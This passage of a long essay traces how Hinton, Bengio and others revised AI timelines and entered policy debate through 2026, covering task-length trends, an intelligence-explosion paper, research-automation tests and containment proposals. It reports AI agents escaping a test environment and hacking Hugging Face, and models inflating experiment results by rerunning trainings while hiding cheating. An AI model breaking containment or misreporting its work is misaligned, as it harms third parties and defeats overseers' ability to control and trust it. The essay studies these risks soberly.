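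The remark about 10 years is more informative. In June 2024 Hinton had given even odds of AI more intelligent than people by 2044. If "a good chance" means at least even odds, his median had come forward by about nine years in ten months but had hardly moved since 2023. He never attached a probability to his 2023 estimate of "five to 20 years". Treating it like Bengio's interval, as a lognormal range with a median of 10 years, gives about a two in three chance of such AI within 12 years, by spring 2035. Someone who believed that in 2023 could have said "a good chance" in 2025 without changing his mind. The 2024 forecast looks out of place, but he may only have been using a round number.

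One reason to think Hinton's timeline really shortened is that he gave the same dates for a harder target. In March 2023 he was talking about general-purpose AI, and in April 2025 about superintelligence. But he often used such terms loosely, so this is weak evidence.

He did tell CBS that AI had "developed even faster than I thought", and he mentioned agents in particular. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task, for instance by browsing the web or running programs, where a chatbot only answers. Hinton brought agents up mainly because they are more dangerous, so they bear on his risk estimate at least as much as on his timeline. (He put the chance of AI taking control at 10 to 20%, and called this "just a wild guess".)

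His other example was the chain of thought that models now write out before they answer. Researchers from the older tradition of AI had insisted that neural networks could not reason properly without built-in logic, and he said they were "just utterly wrong". In 2023, he had said of the missing reasoning, "that will come", and it came within two years. This gave him good reason to trust the rest of his view but less reason to move the dates, because his 2023 range already assumed developers would manage it.

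### Bengio, o3 and the length of tasks

Bengio had more to revise, because he had thought reasoning was the main thing missing. In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The first full *International AI Safety Report* was already written, so Bengio, its chair, added a note before it was published in January 2025. He wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including him, had until recently thought was out of reach.

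Each puzzle in that test shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles resemble the letter strings that Hofstadter used to study analogy. They also test how well a system copes with situations unlike those in its training data, and Bengio had told Ford in 2018 that networks did this badly. So o3's result counted directly against Bengio's old reasons for expecting a long wait. He cautioned, though, that there was no public information about how well o3 handled open-ended work in the real world.

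Bengio looked to METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can finish. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For several years this length doubled about every seven months. Bengio had said that models were furthest behind people in planning, especially over long tasks, and METR's figures showed how fast they were catching up.

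This was better evidence about dates than anything he had in 2023. He could tell from GPT-4 that models were improving, but not how much more they needed to improve. A scale in hours of human work includes familiar points, such as a day or a year, and a steady doubling rate gives an approximate date for reaching each. The scale does not show whether a system that can finish a year-long programming project could also run a clinic or settle a dispute.

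Bengio gave an interval in 2023, but in January 2026 he described a range of outcomes, from AI being able to do most human tasks within five years (by early 2031) to slower progress. He did not assign probabilities to these outcomes. The lognormal reconstruction of his 2023 interval already implies about a one-in-four chance of human-level AI by early 2031, so his new statement is compatible with either a much shorter timeline or an unchanged one.

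### The intelligence explosion paper

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September 2026, gives the fullest account of what Hinton and Bengio now took seriously. The paper, on automating AI research and development (R&D), defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. It came from the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy, and its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. According to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), the authors wrote in a personal capacity.

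In 2018 Bengio called self-improving superintelligence "science fiction". According to 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, Hinton wrote in a post on X on 3 October that the idea was old, but that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe it could happen soon.

Chan and colleagues start from what AI companies report about their own work. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The second figure is more relevant, because a researcher who has an AI write all the code may still decide what to write and why. But it is also less reliable, because Anthropic weights tasks by the human time they would take and relies partly on ratings by its own model, Claude, according to The Rundown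 AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad instruction.

The argument is that as AI gets better at research, it adds to the number of effective researchers, who then build better AI, which adds still more. The argument is mainly about software because new chips take years to design and manufacture, while a better program can be used almost immediately.

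They estimate the size of this workforce from computing power. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (words or fragments of words) a day. In one set of tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, and allowing for a factor of ten either way gives 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The calculation assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power to run than today's. The figure of 500,000 tokens comes from older models that could not do an expert's work, so the true number of researchers may well be towards the lower end.

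Hinton's argument of 2023 about identical copies made the same underlying point but gave no indication of when. The paper adds a rate.

### How fast the feedback could run

More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because the easy discoveries come first. Chan and colleagues describe the balance with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Each improvement then makes the next one come sooner if λ is larger than β, while progress slows if λ is smaller.

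The ratio r = λ/β therefore has to exceed 1 for an explosion. The authors take estimates from a study of three areas of AI research, where the central values of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. With a difference of 0.39, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, nine doublings take

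4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, and what takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

This result depends heavily on r, which nobody knows well. The study's 90% ranges run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values too low for an explosion. If λ were 0.81, for example, r would be about 0.8, each doubling would take 15% longer than the last, and the same nine doublings would take over six years. According to the study, the estimates also come from years when computing power was growing very quickly. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra chips, which would make the true r lower. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r higher.

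The equation also leaves out other limits on the speed of research. Experiments need computing power, and if they have to grow along with the largest models, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. After 2028, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current pace, although models can learn mathematics and programming from their own checked attempts. A large training run can take three months or more, regardless of the number of researchers. A few tasks that AI can't do might also hold up everything else. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on these points mixed, indirect or missing, and conclude that there is "a coherent pathway" to an explosion. That is a fair summary of the present evidence, which shows that an explosion is possible but not that it is likely.

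They think it could bring medical cures forward by years, but also that people could lose control of AI systems or that one company or state could gain overwhelming power. They cite a 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to complete security tests in isolation, coordinated, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They ask governments to find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to constrain its pace, and prepare society for the effects. GovAI's official summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, includes "a speed limit on capabilities growth" among the measures.

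The paper contains no forecast for human-level AI. Its best-known sentence, which Olson (2026) quoted in the headline *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, is about how long governments have to make policy. The authors fear that governments will have no time to act once an intelligence explosion has begun.

### The extrapolation to mid-2028

The closest thing to a date is a remark that "some tentative extrapolations of recent trends" suggest AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. A note cites METR's measurements as the basis. The length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with every seven months before then.

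The two trends give very different forecasts for mid-2028, 21 months after the paper appeared. If AI could complete research tasks that take a person eight hours at the start of that period, doubling every three months would extend that to 1,024 hours after seven doublings, or about six months of full-time work. Doubling every seven months would extend it to 64 hours after three doublings, or eight working days.

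The case for the faster trend is stronger because it is more recent and reflects the methods now in use. But it covers less than three years, and extending it to 2028 assumes that nothing slows it for nearly two more. METR may also find it harder to tell whether the trend is continuing. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

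OpenAI's goal is to have an automated AI researcher by a similar date, March 2028. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its target of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

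OpenAI published more detailed figures on 18 November, according to The Rundown AI. In October, its agents completed an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

These figures allow a rough check on the extrapolation. In March, the odds of success were about 0.30 on the shorter tasks and 0.15 on the longer ones, so doubling the length halved the odds. By October, the odds on the shorter tasks had nearly tripled to 0.85. If doubling the length still halved the odds, that increase corresponds to about one and a half doublings of task length in seven months, or one every four and a half months. At that rate, the task length would grow from one day in September 2026 to about five weeks by mid-2028, which is between the two METR trends.

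Even this may be too fast. Staff changed what they delegated over those months, so part of the improvement may come from people learning which jobs to hand over. The average also hides big differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time on complex code for running models. An agent that can monitor an experiment overnight helps a researcher a lot without doing the researcher's job.

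Researchers at OpenAI found the agents useful. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team in exchange for three months' access to the best agents. Researchers also complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment. In interviews, they credited people with the ideas sampled from the work behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

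Outside evidence on the overall effect is limited. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even if AI did 26% of the work (the company's figure) instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). So if METR is right, AI must also be speeding up much of the work that people still lead.

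### Epoch AI's test of invention

The research group Epoch AI tested models' ability to invent, which OpenAI's figures do not measure. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe asking two models to come up with a new training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen the human method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each got 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access, and had to do everything from the first idea to the final analysis.

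Neither model came close to matching the human method. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of that method's gain on a generous reading, apparently by adapting existing techniques. Its version also made training much slower, and at equal training time the figure fell to 15%. Anthropic's Fable 5 found nothing useful.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If a worthless method's score typically varies by one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will on average be about a point and a half too high. The models' working notes show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Someone would have to check every claim such a system made, which would take up much of the time it saved.

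The test covers a single invention, and Epoch AI chose one that had worked. Many human researchers would also fail to match a successful paper with the same computing budget. Still, newer models struggled even when they probably knew the method from their training data. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score without matching the original, while Fable 5.1 tried the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are still obstacles, and that AI is "far from automating AI R&D". They add that progress has been exceptionally fast. A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees.

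OpenAI's agents were mostly doing well-defined tasks that a person had picked for them, while Epoch AI left its models to work out how to proceed. AI could therefore quite possibly finish months-long projects by mid-2028 and still depend on people to choose them, in which case the 17-month calculation would not apply, because it starts from full automation. The extrapolation does not imply full automation by mid-2028, but even if it did arrive then, progress would not become ten times faster until late 2029. Hinton's 2025 range for superintelligence also starts in 2029.

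### Hinton's autumn remarks and Christiano's three years

Hinton used shorter figures in conversation in the autumn of 2026. In a Guardian interview on 13 October and on the podcast Smart Girl Dumb Questions, he spoke of "a couple of years" and "one or two years". The remarks covered both how soon much more capable AI might arrive and how long governments have left to set rules. The time left to set rules doesn't imply a date for superintelligence. A short time until arrival belongs in his timeline, but only as an early possibility, like his "maybe only five years" in 2023, because he gave no probability that would make it a median.

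Hinton's description of his timeline a month later supports this reading. Sanganee (2026), in *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer*, a report in the Danish newspaper B.T., quotes him before a meeting with European leaders in Dublin. Hinton said he had been telling people that AI would become smarter than them, maybe within 10 years. Then he heard at Paul Christiano's lectures that it might happen in the next 18 months, which he found frightening. He would have had little reason to be startled by 18 months if he had already expected superintelligence in a year or two.

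The headline on that report nevertheless attributes the warning that AI will kill us in three years to a Nobel Prize-winning professor, although it came from Christiano. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the method of training models on human ratings, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, where Hinton introduced him. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes Christiano as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover" in the next three years and "meaningful risks even in the next six to 12 months".

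Field attributes both remarks correctly, but in her headline "the Hinton Lectures" ring "a three-year alarm bell", and a hurried reader could easily mistake the event's name for the speaker's. B.T. drew on a Telegraph story, and its text traces the warning to Christiano's lectures, so the error is in the headline.

Christiano's three-year figure is also an estimate of the risk of AI takeover, although "high" could mean 20% or 60%. It implies a short timeline, because somebody would have to build a system capable of taking over within those three years. Hinton warned from the same stage that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence under control, and said it was closer than he had ever believed, but he gave no date there.

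### The estimates in order

The table lists what each man said at the time, with the dates his words imply. It leaves out the longer timelines Hinton and Bengio remembered in 2023. Hofstadter has given no new figure since then.

| Date | Speaker | What was to arrive | Estimate | Implied dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Hinton | "A.I." (the journalist's term) | "No sooner than 2070" | 2070 or later |
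| 2018 | Hinton | A machine that passes a two-hour Turing test | "A reasonable amount of probability" in 10 to 100 years | 2028–2118 |
| 2018 | Bengio | Human-level AI | "Useless to guess", but not in the next few years | None |
| June 2022 | Hofstadter | A machine that knows itself as well as a person does | "At least decades away" | 2042 or later |
| March 2023 | Hinton | General-purpose AI | "May be 20 years or less" | By 2043 |
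| May 2023 | Hinton | AI smarter than people | Five to 20 years, without ruling out one or two, or 100 | 2028–2043 |
| June 2023 | Bengio | Superhuman AI | 5 to 20 years, 95% confidence | 2028–2043 |
| June 2023 | Hofstadter | AI that eclipses people | Part of him said five years and part said 20; no real idea | None |
| July 2023 | Bengio | Human-level AI | "A few years to a couple of decades" | Mid-2020s to about 2043 |
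| August 2023 | Bengio | Human-level AI | 5 to 20 years, 90% confidence | 2028–2043 |
| June 2024 | Hinton | AI more intelligent than people | Even odds within 20 years | Median 2044 |
| April 2025 | Hinton | Superintelligence | 4 to 19 years, "a good chance" of 10 or less | 2029–2044, good chance by 2035 |
| January 2026 | Bengio | AI that can do most human tasks | Within five years, or slower progress | By early 2031, or later |
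| September 2026 | Chan and colleagues, including Hinton and Bengio | Automation of months-long AI research projects | "Tentative extrapolations" | Mid-2028 |
| October 2026 | Hinton | More capable AI, and the time left to set rules | "A couple of years", "one or two years" | About 2027–2028, partly a policy window |
| November 2026 | Hinton | AI smarter than people | Maybe within 10 years | Maybe by 2036 |
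| November 2026 | Christiano | An AI takeover (a risk estimate) | "High risk" within three years | By late 2029 |

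## The pioneers' part in policy debate, 2025 and 2026

By the autumn of 2026, Hinton and Bengio were briefing US senators, European leaders and the UN Security Council in person. Governments did much less than either man asked. A run of incidents with AI agents probably influenced what governments did at least as much as anyone's forecast.

### LawZero and AI without goals

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that tries to understand the world but does not act in it. He had sketched the idea in May 2023. Goldman (2026) explains in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that companies train their models to pursue objectives, such as being helpful or keeping a user engaged. Bengio thinks systems trained that way can develop hidden goals, mislead people or resist being switched off.

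A Scientist AI would learn only to make honest predictions. If an engineer asked whether a bridge would hold a 40-tonne lorry, it would give a probability, say 97%, and its reasoning. Its training would not reward it for getting the lorry across or pleasing the engineer, so it would have no incentive to distort the figure.

In his April 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio proposed using a Scientist AI as a safeguard on ordinary AI agents. Before an agent takes an action, such as deleting a folder of old records, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause serious harm. If the probability exceeds a fixed limit, a simple program blocks the action.

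The limit would have to be very low. With a limit of one in 10,000, a group of agents that takes 10,000 actions a day, all right at the limit, would have a 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63%, chance of at least one serious accident in a day if the risks are independent. A limit of one in a million would reduce that to about 1%, but the guard would then have to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-10,000 risk, and anyone's accuracy on events that rare is hard to check.

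Critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice as on paper. They also think that the leading models are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. A guard much less capable than the agent it watches may not foresee the results of the agent's actions. People could also misuse an honest predictor by asking it which of a thousand plans would be most likely to bring down a power grid. Bengio accepts that a technical solution is not enough. He told Goldman that LawZero's board, which includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, would help stop the work from becoming "a tool of domination".

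In that January 2026 interview, Bengio said his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how anyone could fix the problem. Now he was very confident that developers could build AI without hidden goals, though he admitted that few people who work on catastrophic risks agreed with him.

His new hope was about whether safe AI is possible, and it depends on his timeline. He expected a solution "in a reasonable number of years", early enough to have an effect before the companies' systems became too powerful. LawZero has two years from that interview if human-level AI arrives in 2028, and twelve if it arrives in 2038. His optimism in January is therefore consistent with the headline of a CBS News interview with him published that November, *We're racing towards huge dangers*.

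### The call to leave the leading companies

On 8 October 2026, Bengio published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, addressed to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He argued that safety work at the companies was not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of getting the next model ready to ship. Sam Altman had told the Security Council two weeks earlier that "we have a choice in front of us". Bengio replied that the heads of the big laboratories were not acting as if they believed this. He also rejected the argument that American companies must reach self-improving AI before China or one another.

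Bengio granted that employees had real reasons to stay, above all that they have far more information and resources than the public. He told Goldman that many of the companies' leaders share his concerns, but that OpenAI and Anthropic think they can do good with AI only if they keep building the most advanced systems. Some of their staff seem to hold a more resigned version of this view. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, described colleagues who assumed the race would happen anyway and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. Someone who holds both views can reasonably think there is still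 useful work to do inside the company.

The case for staying is stronger than Bengio allows. A safety researcher at a company can find a fault in a model before its release, while an outsider can usually do so only afterwards. If that researcher leaves, the company may hire someone less worried. Bengio's advice works best if so many people leave that the company has to slow down, or if they achieve more elsewhere. He was also recruiting for LawZero and groups like it, which he wrote lacked "time, and people like you".

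His short timeline makes the advice harder to defend. A new laboratory has time to develop a different kind of AI if 15 years remain, but if only two or three do, the people who can still change the systems that matter are mostly those already working on them.

### A ban on superintelligence and a register of escapes

In October 2025, Hinton and Bengio signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised. The signatories asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support.

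The statement went much further than the 2023 pause letter, which asked for only six months and which Hinton had not signed. It was also harder to turn into law, because nobody knows in advance which training run would produce superintelligence. The pause applied to systems more powerful than GPT-4, a threshold a regulator could have approximated by the computing power used in training. The signatories cited the companies' stated aim of building superintelligence in the coming decade, so a reader could take the statement seriously without trusting any researcher's forecast.

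A year later, they signed a more practical letter about containment, which means testing a model in an isolated computer environment so that it cannot affect anything outside. More than 400 scientists, nearly 70 of them Canadian, released the letter on 13 October 2026, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026). That summer, OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and other companies had since disclosed similar incidents.

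The scientists asked for an international body to set common standards for containment, which Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, describes as standards for models that can hack. Developers would also report to the body every security incident in which containment failed, and it would eventually publish the reports so that others could learn from them. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, told BetaKit that he and his colleagues drafted the letter after talking to AI and security researchers. They warned that incidents would become "far more damaging" to critical infrastructure if developers did not change course.

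Bengio did not think containment would be enough. At a UN meeting in September, he said that serious risk requires a system with a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and surroundings that let it act, according to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026). Containment addresses only the surroundings. He said that if AI kept improving and nobody solved alignment, some systems would almost certainly become smart enough to get past people's defences, perhaps by persuading someone to help. His earlier projects addressed the other two conditions: the ban on superintelligence he had backed in 2025 would limit ability, and LawZero was working on goals.

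### Approval before release

On 23 September, Bengio opened a UN Security Council meeting that France had convened, according to Dakota Free Press' *Computer Scientists to Security Council* (2026). In his speech, published as *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he called for the most advanced AI to be licensed, as medicine, aviation and nuclear energy are. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and safe to deploy. They would have to report all security incidents and carry liability insurance. Hinton and Bengio had argued in 2024 that developers should bear the burden of proof.

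Drug regulation is the most familiar version of this system. Before a company can sell a new medicine, it must get permission to test it on people, run trials, and submit the results to a regulator, which can refuse approval. A company can sell most other products, such as a new kind of ladder, without prior approval, but a court may make it pay if the ladder collapses. The threat of having to pay afterwards is a poor deterrent for a product that could cause a catastrophe, because the damage might exceed the value of everything the company owns.

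Drug trials also show what such evidence can prove. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a heart attack because of it, the regulator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. (For n patients the limit is 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is roughly 5%.) An AI developer could cheaply run a million tests, and if none failed, the same rule would put the failure rate below three in a million with the same confidence.

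But the rule depends on a system behaving in tests as it will in use. A drug can't detect that it is in a trial, whereas the agents Bengio described to the Security Council had tried to evade detection and had altered their answers to hide their cheating. Even many clean tests of such a system might prove very little. Bengio sees this as a reason for stricter approval, but it also means that a regulator might not know what evidence to ask for.

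### Hinton in Washington and Dublin

Hinton's most prominent audience in the United States was a group of senators from both parties, at a private briefing on 16 September. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, had called it to discuss the "extraordinary dangers" of AI, Curi (2026) reported beforehand in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*. The other speakers on the programme were Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to Stan (2026) in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

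As he left, Hinton said that Congress had "a year maybe" to set limits (Fourlis, 2026, *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο*). This was an estimate of how long Congress had to act, not a forecast of when superintelligence would arrive.

That same week, a Republican senator tried to fast-track a bill that would have let the government shut down a dangerous AI system, but a single objection from another Republican stopped it, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). Fourlis reports that the objector was Rand Paul, who was worried about innovation, and that Hinton also wanted a law requiring shutdown mechanisms in advanced models. But Hinton told CNN that a kill switch would not work in the long run.

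Two months later, on 13 November, Hinton spoke in Dublin to the leaders of the EU's 27 member states at their first meeting devoted to AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*, described the agenda as "competitiveness first". The other outside speaker was Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral. According to Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026), Mensch was to discuss Europe's position in the global industry, and Hinton was to cover safety, cybersecurity, jobs and the effects on society. Burne (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*, reported Hinton's warning that humanity could be "toast" if it cannot control AI.

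The results mostly matched Mensch's half of the programme. The leaders called for more investment and closer cooperation to make Europe competitive, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen spoke of seven "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI, and about €30 billion to develop them. On safety, António Costa, the president of the European Council, stressed supervision and international cooperation. He said the EU would return to the subject in February 2027, which is five months into Hinton's year.

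Zhao, Zhang and Gao (2026) write in *Dublin summits advance Europe's role in Ukraine talks, expose AI challenges* that the meetings left questions about AI investment unresolved. The EU leaders' meeting was informal, a format they use more for discussion than for decisions, so the lack of new safety rules is only weak evidence that Hinton failed to persuade them.

### Access and effect

A government that invites someone to speak wants to hear from them, or wants the public to see it listening. To show that the speaker had an effect, one would have to identify a decision the government would not otherwise have made.

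At the Security Council meeting, Bengio shared the session with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, and he later wrote that Altman and Dario Amodei gave speeches very similar to his. The United States nevertheless rejected international controls on AI, while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The United States can veto any Council resolution, so the Council could not have imposed controls without its support. That month, Donald Trump convened a group of technology executives, who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

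Congress was more active. By early December, members had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law, according to Transformer. All three would create a regulator for advanced AI with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, as Bengio had urged. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. That description fits what happened to Hugging Face. The draft would also let the government limit how fast AI abilities grow, a measure linked to the intelligence explosion paper that Hinton and Bengio co-wrote.

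These similarities are suggestive, but many people were making the same proposals. The timing also counts against a large role for Hinton's briefing. On 10 September, six days before the briefing, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. The drafts would also be more urgent if Hinton's "year maybe" had set their timetable, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

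Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, gave senators a clearer short timeline than Hinton, whose "a year maybe" included no probability or date of arrival. On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo told a subcommittee that he gave about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate their research by the end of 2028. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he illustrated this by saying that about a thousand agents had attacked Hugging Face as a group, and that automated companies would have groups hundreds of times larger.

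On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that a tipping point might be near, after which AI would improve itself without human direction. He called for countries to agree that people must always stay in control. His position was close to the argument of the intelligence explosion paper, though company leaders had been saying much the same since September. Burnham then indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI.

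The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, based his case more on risks that were already visible. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, he asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He said that more openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). This resembles the scientists' request of six weeks earlier. In Xinhua's account, he does not mention Hinton or Bengio, or give a date for human-level AI.

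The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes the passage). Bengio had used the same three examples in the same chamber two months earlier, but they are obvious ones, and Guterres may have chosen them independently. A stronger connection between the two men is the UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs and Guterres asked countries to use as their shared source of evidence.

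The incidents and the resignations probably did more than the pioneers to put AI on these agendas. Hiscott and Hendrycks write that public attention began to surge with Coxon's resignation on 9 September, and that company chiefs added to it by calling for a slowdown. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had also suggested an international body, a "technology stability board" with incident reporting, about two weeks before the scientists published their letter.

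In September 2025, a group that included Hinton and Bengio urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international "red lines" that would ban uses such as putting AI in command of nuclear weapons, as SpaceDaily reported. With under four weeks left, governments had not reached an agreement, and Guterres was asking for another year.

The clearest effect of either man's campaigning in 2026 is financial. According to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*, Bengio wrote in October that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to LawZero, which was preparing to expand to Berlin by November. The plan was his own, and it is hard to imagine the two governments funding it without him. The sum is small by industry standards. At the price Bengio gave the Senate in 2023, it would have paid for training about two large models.

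### The case against acting on short timelines

People who expect human-level AI soon can still oppose quick regulation by arguing that rules written in a hurry are likely to be bad. For example, the threshold in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would already need rewriting because it counted only the computing power used in training.

Early rules can also protect the companies they are meant to restrain. A licensing process that costs $10 million would be a minor expense for OpenAI but half the budget of a start-up with $20 million. Global News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* raises the question of what the two companies had to gain from warning about their own products while helping to shape the rules. Bengio told the Security Council that he understood such distrust, but that many independent experts had confirmed the dangerous behaviour. This answers the suspicion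 that the companies invented the danger, but they could still profit from the rules meant to address it.

If AI can bring medical cures forward, as its developers hope, delaying it would also delay those cures, and a country that slows down alone may fall behind. The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed. The pioneers also risk their credibility. If September 2027 passes without disaster, some legislators will remember that Hinton gave them a year and will take the next warning less seriously, even though he never said that disaster would strike when the year was up.

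Whether waiting is better depends on how easily a legislature can correct its mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule written now has a 40% chance of suiting the dangerous systems when they arrive, while a rule written in 2028 would have an 80% chance because people will know more. Suppose also that there is a 25% chance the systems arrive before 2028.

- If the legislature acts now and never revises the rule, it has a suitable rule in place 40% of the time.
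- If it waits until 2028, it has one 60% of the time (0.75 × 80%).
- If it acts now and rewrites the rule in 2028, it has one 70% of the time (0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 80%).

On these figures, a one-in-four chance of early arrival doesn't justify a permanent rule now, because the chance would have to be above 50%. A one-in-four chance does justify a rule that legislators will actually revisit, provided the rule doesn't cost too much in the meantime.

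The pioneers' proposals differ a good deal in this respect. Reporting containment failures requires few resources and produces information needed for later rules. A licensing system requires more and is harder to undo, because the regulator's staff and the companies that already hold licences gain a reason to keep it. A ban on superintelligence would sacrifice little if superintelligence is far off, but a great deal if it is close and would have been safe. In 2024 a group of scientists asked states to prepare for advanced AI "regardless of their development timescale", in a statement reproduced in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Incident reporting comes closest to meeting that request, and it is also the proposal that Guterres took up.

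## The dispute over their record as forecasters

Legislators heard Hinton say in September 2026 that Congress had "a year maybe", but one of his earlier forecasts had already proved wrong. In 2016 he had said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do better than them. Ten years later the profession was still growing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was using the mistake to argue that nobody should take Hinton's forecasts seriously. If Huang is right, the pioneers' change of mind in 2023 gives other people little reason to change theirs.

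### The prediction about radiologists

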